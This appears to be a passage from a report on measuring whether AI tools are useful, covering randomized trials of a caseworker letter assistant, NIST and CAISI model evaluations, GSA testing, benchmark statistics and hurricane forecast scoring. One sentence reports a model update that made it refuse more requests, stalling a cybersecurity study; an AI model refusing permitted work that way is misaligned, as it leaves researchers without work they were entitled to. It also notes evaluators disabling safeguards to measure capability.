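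Averaging the logarithms of writing times can mislead a budget holder. Suppose the assistant cuts the time for each of nine letters from 20 minutes to 14 but lengthens a complicated one from ten hours to eleven. The average on the log scale shows a saving of 27%, while total time rises from 780 minutes to 786. The agency should therefore register total hours as a second outcome. If the log average shows a saving but total hours rise, the agency might give the assistant only to staff who write short letters.

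Software can log when a caseworker opens and finishes a letter, and how much of that time they were active. The trial then doesn't have to rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved, which were the main weakness of the Copilot pilots. The log must also record later work, such as a phone call or an appeal caused by a confusing letter, so that this time is included in the total.

The agency also needs a limit on how much quality may fall, such as no more than two extra letters with errors per hundred. Without one, a tool that produced bad letters quickly would pass. The graders should not know who used the assistant, so someone has to remove identifying details and shuffle the letters. Two graders should mark the same letters so the agency can measure how well they agree. Kelly and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 0.70 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Graders may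 still recognise AI prose, which the agency could test by asking them to guess which letters had AI help.

Caseworkers will know whether they have an AI assistant, and those who expect it to help may work harder with it. The comparison group could use the same program with the AI features switched off. Its members would still know they lacked the AI, but the agency wouldn't credit the AI with the benefits of other features, such as a better text editor. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat users' expectations either as a source of error to remove or as part of real use. Staff enthusiasm would also affect results after an agency buys the assistant, but it may fade, so results from the third month should count for more than those from the first week.

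### Training, non-use and sharing

Training can greatly change the result. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift in people who had never used generative AI, though the same people might do well after six months of learning. If the agency plans to train everyone who gets a licence, the treatment group should get that training too, and the trial will measure the combined effect of the assistant and the training. To measure what the assistant adds by itself, the agency has to give both groups the same general training.

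Some people with a licence will hardly use it, but leaving them out would undo the randomization. The main analysis should compare everyone offered the assistant with everyone not offered it, a method called *intention-to-treat*. This comparison is also the relevant one for an agency deciding whether to buy licences, since the agency pays for unused licences too.

The effect is harder to detect when some people who are offered the assistant don't use it. If 60% use it and save 10%, the average saving across the group is about 6%. The sample then has to grow by a factor of 1/0.6², from 354 to 982 letters per group. If 20% of the comparison group also use a similar tool they found themselves, the gap in use falls to 40 percentage points and the agency needs 2,210 letters per group. By the end of Anthropic's trial with social scientists, the gap in regular use of coding agents was 19 points.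 If the gap were that small throughout its own trial, the agency would need almost 9,800 letters per group.

Paskov and colleagues collected several ways to keep a comparison group away from AI. Researchers can monitor use, block websites, hand out restricted laptops or schedule the groups at different times. They can also offer an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Excluding rule-breakers can bias the result if they differ from the other participants, so it is better to prevent rule-breaking in the first place. A government employer can easily block chatbots on office computers. But if its caseworkers normally use free chatbots, a comparison group without them shows how the office worked some years ago rather than how it would work without the purchase.

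### Publishing the result

Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not going to be published, because of security or commercial secrecy. Benefit letters give little reason for secrecy, but a supplier may still object to publishing a bad result. The agency should put its right to publish into the contract before the trial begins. One interviewee thought contracts could secure this right, though it depends on bargaining power. An agency considering 5,000 licences has some leverage with the supplier.

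The published account should name the exact version of the model and its settings, and disclose any free access or support from the supplier. It should also report harms, such as staff trusting the drafts too much or losing the habit of writing. Kelly and colleagues would also like researchers to share anonymised data and code, so that outsiders can rerun the analysis and repeat the trial with new people. They cite research showing that repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. If the effect in the agency's trial shrank by half, a saving of 15% would become one of about 8%, and the purchase would no longer be worth the money. The effect would probably shrink less if the trial was large and its analysis was registered in advance, but a supplier still shouldn't treat one good result as settled.

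### When the model changes and everyone already uses AI

A trial may take six months, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. Suppliers can also change a model without notice. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

How much a model update during a trial matters depends on what the agency wants to know. If the update reaches all users at once, the comparison stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service instead of one fixed model. Subscribers buy a changing service anyway. If some participants get the update before others, the treatment differs within the group and the result is hard to interpret. The interviewees proposed that developers keep a fixed, labelled version available until a study ends. This would solve the problem, though it would give the developer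 some control over a test of its own product.

The agency could also continue the trial by giving each new version to a random half of the caseworkers for its first six weeks while the others keep the old one. If the first trial found a saving of 10% and the next version cut the remaining time by another 8%, the work would take 0.9 × 0.92, or about 83%, of the original time, a saving of about 17%. The uncertainty accumulates with each comparison, so after several versions the agency would have only a rough idea of the total saving, though it would still know whether the latest upgrade was worth paying for.

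Comparing versions also helps when there is no group left that doesn't use AI to compare against, as in METR's pilot with Fable 5. If all of an agency's staff already use AI, the agency only has to decide whether to replace its current tool.

Where the tool is new, a *staggered rollout* provides a temporary comparison group. The agency can't train 5,000 people in one week, so it could draw lots to decide which offices get the assistant first, with four waves six weeks apart. Until the last wave, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without the assistant. According to one interviewee, companies rarely make this kind of comparison, although it takes little extra effort because they release products in phases anyway. The order has to be random, or at least depend on something unrelated to the staff, such as when an office gets new computers.

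A staggered rollout can't show effects that take years to appear, such as a loss of writing skill, because the comparison ends once every office has the assistant. The agency could keep a small random group waiting longer, but if the assistant works, that group would go without the benefit in the meantime.

### Who gains, and what a trial costs

If new caseworkers, who make up half the staff, saved 30% and experienced ones took 16% longer, the agency would find an average saving of 10%. It would be best to buy licences only for new staff, but a trial that reported just the average would lead the agency to buy them for everyone and waste half the money. A trial with 354 letters per group would detect a difference this large. Kelly and colleagues say that detecting subtler differences takes roughly four times the usual sample, which here would be about 1,400 letters per group. The agency should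 name one or two such comparisons in advance and treat any others as ideas for the next trial.

A large agency could afford a trial like this. With one letter per person, a year's licences and training for 354 people would cost about £142,000. Two graders spending 15 minutes each on 708 letters would add about £9,000. The caseworkers' writing time isn't counted because they would have had to write the letters anyway. With £100,000 for analysts, the total is about £250,000, or an eighth of the first year's bill for all 5,000 staff. If the trial had a one-in-five chance of preventing a useless £2 million purchase, its expected saving would be £400,000 in the first year. The agency could also try out the instructions and timing software on AI agents before involving any people, as one interviewee suggested. Such pilots might find badly designed tasks cheaply, but they can't replace human participants.

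A town council with 40 caseworkers lacks both the staff and the money for its own trial, so it would have to rely on other people's results. The interviewees wanted several organisations to contribute to shared libraries of standard tasks, with agreed rules for choosing comparison groups. The twelve bodies in the British Copilot experiment could have pooled their data this way. Whoever ran such a library would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly to limit contamination.

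## Blind testing and purchasing tests by the US government

In July 2026 NIST began building AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. A developer can keep test questions from its own training team, but customers have to take its word for that, and it can't make rivals take its test. NIST sells no models, and it can put competing products through the same test and publish the bad scores along with the good ones.

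The US government also tests models because it competes with China and buys software. So far it has mostly measured what models can do rather than how much they improve people's work.

### Hidden data and common scoring

AITE has two kinds of participants, according to the road map from NIST (2026). Data providers contribute a dataset that others can't access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and model providers submit the models. Both take part voluntarily and agree to the programme's rules. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment, in the order they arrive, and scores them with the same metric. It then publishes each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty.

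NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests. In each one, the model receives text and an image and answers in text.

| Test | Why it matters | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Experts tune these tiny electron traps largely by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genome variant curation | Checking DNA sequencing and clinical tests requires carefully curated reference data | 10,000 | Average error rate |
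| Public safety events | People struggle to watch many camera feeds at once | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function is usually a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms, and the weights can decide which model wins. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show an emergency. Model A misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms, while model B misses 40 and raises 10. If both kinds of error count equally, B wins with a cost of 50 to A's 100. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, A wins with 190 to B's 410. Someone who knows how a control room works should therefore help choose the weights.

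NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. AITE started with results from a single open-source model from autumn 2025, which NIST lists as "Example Model 1", so the first results provide little information about any product.

NIST's policy is to post the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. A developer therefore can't enter ten versions and reveal only the best, as some companies could on Chatbot Arena. But a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to enter. Keeping the test data secret also prevents outsiders from finding any wrong answers in it.

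NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and says that a score is not an endorsement. The programme could become more useful to buyers as more of them contribute data. A hospital group could supply its own scans and learn which of the submitted models reads them best, without giving the scans to any developer. It still wouldn't learn whether its radiologists work faster with that model.

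### Face recognition as a precedent

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the companies don't have, such as visa photos and mugshots. It publishes the results under each company's name. The tests confirmed the industry's claims of rapid progress. In searches of a large database, the most accurate programs failed about 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

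NIST's tests also helped to correct a seller's claims. IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as one of the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for these claims. Its complaint cited NIST's tests, in which IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best and had error rates that varied with people's sex and region of birth. NIST had not set out to check IntelliVision's advertising, but the regulator could compare the advertising with NIST's published scores.

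Face recognition is easier to score than office work such as writing a policy briefing, because there is only one correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person.

### Grading Chinese models

NIST's AI testing centre can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download and run it. In April 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

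CAISI treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. In its statistical model, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The centre estimated every θ and δ from the test results and converted the abilities to a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 999. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

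The individual scores help to explain why CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
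| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| Three mathematics contests, averaged | 96% | 94% |

DeepSeek's technical report did not include the first three benchmarks, on which its model averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. On the other six, the two models are practically equal, at 88% and 87%. DeepSeek could look competitive without misreporting anything, and CAISI reproduced its reported result on GPQA-Diamond.

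Contamination may explain part of this pattern, since CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the hacking benchmark is public and DeepSeek's model did badly on it too. The mathematics contests also can't separate strong models well, since even GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on each.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result, but it still had to decide how to weight them. It gave five fields equal weight, so the single puzzle benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. In a simple average with these weights, DeepSeek's model trails Opus 4.6 by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 5 if all nine benchmarks counted equally. CAISI's statistical model is more complicated than an average, but its estimate of the lag also depends on the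 weights.

CAISI also compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. List prices alone would not have shown which model was cheaper to use, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input text but less for output.

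In July the centre checked the Chinese company Z.ai's claims about its model GLM-5.2. The company had called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding when it came out, but not that it matched those versions of Opus. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, a gap of about three standard errors. The older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

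### Can a government grade its rivals' products fairly?

The US government has a stake in these results. A March 2026 NIST presentation lists support for the adoption of American AI abroad among CAISI's aims (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states that the centre's successor, CAISSI, is to help ensure American dominance of international standards, and refers to some foreign systems as those of "adversaries".

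This interest shows in what the government chooses to measure and announce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in adoption as well as performance, though having fewer users is not a defect in a model. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted". In another evaluation, NIST scored the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on how often it agreed with Communist Party talking points, a kind of test the White House had requested.

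NIST's presentation describes agreements under which CAISI gets early access to American developers' models and shares the results confidentially, whereas the White House told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers can't buy those versions, so the scores may overstate what customers would get, especially for hacking tasks.

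However, CAISI tried to run the Chinese models well. It used the developers' recommended settings and gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. The model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. CAISI also published findings favorable to the Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek's lower costs.

Outside estimates are similar, at least for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model released four months earlier, which is at the low end of that range. The two institutes work together and jointly tested another Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But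 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an estimate for the later GLM-5.3 from Epoch AI, which is not part of any government.

The scores therefore seem fairly reliable. Nobody in this group has checked the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek's overall ability, which depends more on CAISI's choice of benchmarks and weights.

### Testing before buying

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, launched a platform called USAi in August 2025. It gives agencies chat, code generation and document summaries for free. GSA presents it as a way for agencies to measure how different AI systems perform before deciding what to buy.

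In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help with the testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality" in real users' workflows. CAISI and GSA also intend to produce guidelines for assessing products before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. These evaluations could come much closer to measuring usefulness than a mathematics contest does, but the announcement doesn't specify the measures. An agency testing document summaries might time how long its staff spend checking them, or it might only confirm that the summaries are produced and are mostly accurate.

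The announcement also includes no promise to publish the results. Agencies could still use unpublished results to choose well, but a state government considering the same product would have to run its own tests. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a bad result had ever stopped a purchase.

GSA wants agencies to adopt AI faster, which could affect the questions it tests. Suppose an agency compares five assistants that each save a user between two and eight minutes a week, and a licence costs as much as ten minutes of staff time a week. The agency should buy none of them, but a test that only ranks the products will still produce a winner. The platform's usage dashboards could make the problem worse, because staff may often use a free tool that isn't worth its full price.

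A buyer has reasons to test honestly. A bad choice harms it, and comparing several sellers' models should help it negotiate. GSA may well be impartial between American suppliers, but it is harder for it to be impartial about whether agencies should use AI at all. CAISI can't easily correct for this bias, because its own aims include spreading AI through the US economy. Setting a minimum benefit before each test, as the benefits agency would do for its letter-writing assistant, would reduce the problem.

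### From test questions to an agency's work

Agencies will find few ready-made tests that resemble their work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* assesses benchmarks against six criteria drawn from research on public administration. It found the biggest gaps in relevance to the public sector and in measures beyond accuracy, such as running costs and fairness to different groups of people. It also cites earlier reviews, which found that only about 30% of benchmarks included realistic simulations or conditions like those in the field, over 80% reported only whether answers matched exactly, and fewer than 20% of studies tested whether differences between systems were statistically significant.

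The paper argues that a benchmark should follow a whole process, citing research on failures such as MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, where too much attention had gone to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. The criteria are deliberately ideal and leave out whether anyone could afford to build such a benchmark. A test that fails some of them can still help an agency rule out a bad product.

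Even a realistic test contains only a sample of the questions an agency will face. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

Suppose an agency asks a model 100 questions from the public, ten times each, and the model always gets the same 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and more runs would not change that. If the agency drew the 100 questions at random from the many thousands it receives, the standard error of the generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report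 an interval from about 78% to 82%, which is much too narrow for predicting how the model will do on new questions.

NIST highlights *generalized linear mixed models*, which can estimate an AI model's ability together with how much the questions vary in difficulty. CAISI uses a closely related method that treats AI models as students. Mixed models can measure uncertainty more precisely, but only if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

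They also can't correct for a test's unrepresentative mix of questions unless the evaluator knows the real mix. A model that answers 95% of routine questions and 50% of complicated ones correctly will score 90.5% on a test where 90% of the questions are routine, but would get only 81.5% right at an agency where 70% are routine.

When NIST announced NIST AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmarks, it also acknowledged that these benchmarks can't meet all the objectives of an evaluation, though they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It asked the public when other methods work better.

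An agency that wants a broader test could use *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST proposed in August 2026 (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment combines "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. For the benefits agency, an event might be a morning of timed letter writing, and a tool might be a log of corrections. The framework is meant to capture real-world outcomes, so it could be used to measure usefulness. But if every agency designs its own assessment, the results may be as hard to compare as those of the twelve British bodies that tried Copilot.

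### What the White House asked for on productivity

The AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, directed NIST to lead projects in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, partly to "measure how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in those domains".

As of March 2026, NIST was still designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity. It was also planning online discussions about barriers to adoption in healthcare, education and finance, and hoped to use them to collect examples of successful and unsuccessful use.

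The plan is worded as if productivity will rise, and NIST goes further by making "substantial productivity increases" a goal of its manufacturing and cybersecurity pilots. People running a pilot with that goal may be tempted to choose tasks where AI already does well. Pre-registration and a promise to publish the results even if AI slows work down would guard against this.

None of these programmes yet measures usefulness. AITE tests models without users, CAISI's evaluations cover ability, security and running costs, and the USAi agreement provides only for developing methods. The centre's draft guide to measuring uplift is a step towards measuring usefulness, but it is advice for other evaluators. The duties NIST now lists for CAISSI include assessing national security risks and foreign systems, but not measuring productivity.

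## Hurricane forecasts scored by a government agency

Every year, the US National Hurricane Center scores the forecasts it uses to warn people about storms. Its forecast records go back to 1954. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the Center began using AI models in late June 2025. It could score them with the method it already used for older models and its own forecasters. Google DeepMind's model has since predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts at most lead times, but it has done no better at predicting their strength.

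### How the Center scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the storm, analysts use all the available data to reconstruct its actual path and strength. The Center's *Forecast Verification* calls this reconstruction the *best track* and treats it as the truth. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots.

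Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also runs a simple baseline model. For track, the baseline uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. A forecast's skill is its improvement on that baseline:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

If the baseline misses by 100 nautical miles and the forecast by 70, the skill is 30%. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and a forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill.

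The 2025 Atlantic season shows why the baseline matters, because official five-day intensity forecasts had larger errors than before but more skill. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which contains the Center's official scores for that year, gives an average error of 20.4 knots for these forecasts, compared with 13.6 over the previous five years. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest category, and the baseline's error almost doubled, from 19.9 knots to 37.8. Skill therefore rose from 32% to 46%.

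The Center compares models only on forecast times for which it has a forecast from every model, so a developer can't improve its average by skipping difficult storms. It also leaves out models that were available less than two-thirds of the time. Forecasters have three hours to prepare each forecast, and the main American weather model, the GFS, finishes about an hour too late, so the Center scores its previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest position. The scores therefore reflect what forecasters could have used, whereas benchmarks usually ignore whether an answer would have arrived too late.

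### The path of the storm

Conventional models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. DeepMind's model instead learned patterns from decades of global weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms. It produces many possible forecasts for each storm, and the Center scores their average. These were the average track errors in 2025, in nautical miles:

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
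|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at three days but slightly higher at five. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage came at longer lead times, with errors 27% lower at four days and 22% lower at five.

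The five-day averages cover only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, and forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. If the 59 Atlantic forecasts came from six storms, and half of the variation in errors was common to all forecasts of a storm, they would contain about as much information as 11 forecasts of 11 different storms. The Center's tables don't include confidence intervals, and with so few independent forecasts, the gap between 168.5 and 173.1 is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy.

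### The strength of the storm

The intensity errors, in knots, are less flattering to DeepMind:

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic and did worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Center's final tables, it beat the official Atlantic intensity forecasts at only three of the eight lead times and tied at a fourth, though Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says it beat them at most lead times.

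Separate scores for track and intensity matter even more for the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to Local 10, its track errors in 2025 were lower than those of the official forecasts, but it had no skill on intensity. AI models tend to underestimate the strength of storms, and *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to correct this. A single overall score could have hidden the problem from forecasters, who need to know which model to trust for track and which for intensity.

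### The developer's extra day

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners published a paper on the model in *Nature*. *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's summary, reports an average gain of a full day, meaning that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company tested this on storms from 2023 and 2024. Such a test is weaker than a live one, even if the training data exclude those years, because developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on those storms.

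The Center's scores of live forecasts in 2025 support the claim about track when DeepMind's model is compared with other individual models. In the Atlantic, its three-day track error was 66.5 nautical miles, lower than the two-day errors of seven of the eight other individual models in the table. The eighth, the European Centre's conventional model, had a two-day error of 65.2 nautical miles. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's three-day error was lower than the two-day errors of all eight.

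However, forecasters before DeepMind already used blends of several models, known as consensus aids, and their own judgment, rather than relying on individual models. By interpolation, the official Atlantic forecasts reached an error of 66.5 nautical miles at about 63 hours. DeepMind's forecasts reached it at 72 hours, a gain of about nine hours. In the eastern Pacific the gain was about 15 hours. These figures are rough because the averages for different lead times cover somewhat different sets of forecasts. They are more relevant to the public than the full-day gain, because the public already received the official forecasts.

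On intensity in the eastern Pacific in 2025, the result depends on which model DeepMind is compared with. One of the company's charts uses HWRF, a specialised hurricane model. DeepMind's three-day error of 12.9 knots was slightly lower than HWRF's two-day error of 13.2 knots, which again suggests a gain of a day. But one version of HWRF's successor, HAFS, had a lower three-day error than DeepMind, at 12.0 knots. In the Atlantic, the claim held against every individual model in the table.

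### The 2026 season

Through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts had up to 30% less error than the official ones at five days, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by Local 10's hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. This is a much greater achievement than a skill of 30% against the simple baseline. DeepMind's intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and the best came from HCCA, which blends several models and corrects for their past biases.

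James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled these unofficial scores during the season, when only a provisional best track was available. The official report for 2025 came out in March 2026. The scores also combine the Atlantic with the Pacific, which was much busier. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane in the whole season, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) from NOAA, the Center's parent agency. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's long-range advantage was already larger in the Pacific in 2025, so the 30% may be a poor guide to the Atlantic.

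The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle in October. Conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Panhandle from the start. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model's forecast of the storm's strength was less accurate than the official one. KION reports that both the Center and Google DeepMind have warned against judging a model by a single storm.

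A model can also have a low average error and still be hard to use. Suppose one model's landfall forecast alternates every six hours between 50 miles too far east and 50 miles too far west, while another's is always 60 miles too far east. The first has the lower error, but county officials who followed it would keep changing their minds about evacuating. Something like this happened with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September. DeepMind's model had the lowest track error, but its track shifted far more between forecasts than the official one. The Center gives up some accuracy to avoid such shifts. It also measures consistency, but its published comparison covers 2023 to 2025 and leaves out DeepMind's model.

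### A scorer that works with the developer

The Center helped develop the model it scores. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes a direct partnership with Google DeepMind, and Meszaros reports that the Center's staff regularly give the company feedback. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who helped produce the official 2025 scores, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. So did Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, and Hogsett, who led the Center's adoption of AI models. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that Hogsett founded a private company, HurriLab, in June 2026 and that its analysis of Isaias ranked DeepMind first.

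The Center controls the design, data and publication, but its staff share the credit if the model does well. They also have a reason to favour the official forecasts, which are their own work. In the Q&A, Hogsett encouraged people to focus on the official forecast and described it as more skilful than any individual model. The Center's own tables show that this was not true of track forecasts in 2025.

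There is little room for either interest to affect the scores, because scoring is mostly measuring distances. The best track does involve judgment, since analysts smooth out short-term wobbles, and this can move a storm's recorded position by five to ten miles or more. That could affect the comparison at 12 hours, where DeepMind led the official Atlantic forecast by only 0.8 nautical miles, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 15 nautical miles at three days. Outsiders can also calculate the scores themselves, as the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee does during the season. The Center also publishes its own failures, such as missing its official 2025 Atlantic targets for two-day forecasts of both track (an error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52) and intensity (13.7 knots against 10).

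### From a better forecast to a better evacuation

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour and killed dozens of people. A week earlier, when other models predicted different paths, DeepMind's model correctly predicted the storm's path and strength, according to WUSF (2025). The company cites Melissa as an example of real-world impact because its model helped the Center warn people early. That may be right, and the warning may have saved lives, but the scores measure only the forecast, not how many lives the model saved.

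The scores don't show how much the model improved the official forecast. The forecasters could see DeepMind's output, so the official scores already include some of its benefit. Comparing years doesn't isolate the model's effect either. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, before the Center used the model, and the 2025 forecasts set none. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its blends. It could measure part of the improvement with little work by recalculating those blends without the model and scoring both versions. To include the forecasters' judgment, it could have two teams forecast the same storms, one with the model and one without.

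Measuring the effect on evacuations would be much harder. A controlled experiment would require withholding a better forecast from some coastal towns, which would be unethical. The Center issues coastal warnings about 36 hours before dangerous conditions arrive. At that range, DeepMind's track error in 2025 was seven nautical miles lower than the official one in the Atlantic and less than one nautical mile lower in the Pacific. The larger gains at four and five days could help hospitals and islands that need longer to prepare, but only if officials act that early. Whether they do depends on roads, shelters, money and public trust in the warning.

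### Storms, letters and lessons

The Center can score AI models so well partly because the outcome of each forecast is known within days, and because no developer can train a model on a storm that hasn't happened. NIST, by contrast, has to keep its test data secret to prevent developers from training on it. The Center also had its scoring rules long before Google had a hurricane model to promote, so neither organization could have designed the rules to suit the model.

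Probably the biggest advantage of evaluating hurricane forecasts is that ten models can predict the same storm without affecting its path or each other's results, so the Center can compare them without randomizing. A school can't compare AI tutors this way, because a pupil who has learned fractions from one tutor can't learn them for the first time from another. The school needs comparison groups and may wait months for exam results. But it can use exams that existed before the tutors and that the tutors' makers don't mark. Economists evaluating the essay platform Letrus in Brazil used national writing tests this way.

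Office work can be evaluated only partly in the way hurricane forecasts are. Several assistants can draft the same benefits letter, and graders can compare the drafts as the National Hurricane Center compares forecasts. But a caseworker who has already read the file will write a second letter faster, so measuring the time saved still requires a randomized trial. Next month's cases, like next month's storms, can't already be in a model's training data, but most offices have no agreed correct answers to score the drafts against.

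The method is easiest to apply to other predictions. If a benefits agency wants software to forecast the number of claims next month, it can use last month's number as the baseline. If the baseline is wrong by 400 claims on average and the software by 300, the software has a skill of 25%, and the agency can score rival products on the same months. Fraud predictions are harder to score. An agency that investigates only the claims its software flags will never learn about the fraud the software missed, so it would also have to investigate some claims at random.

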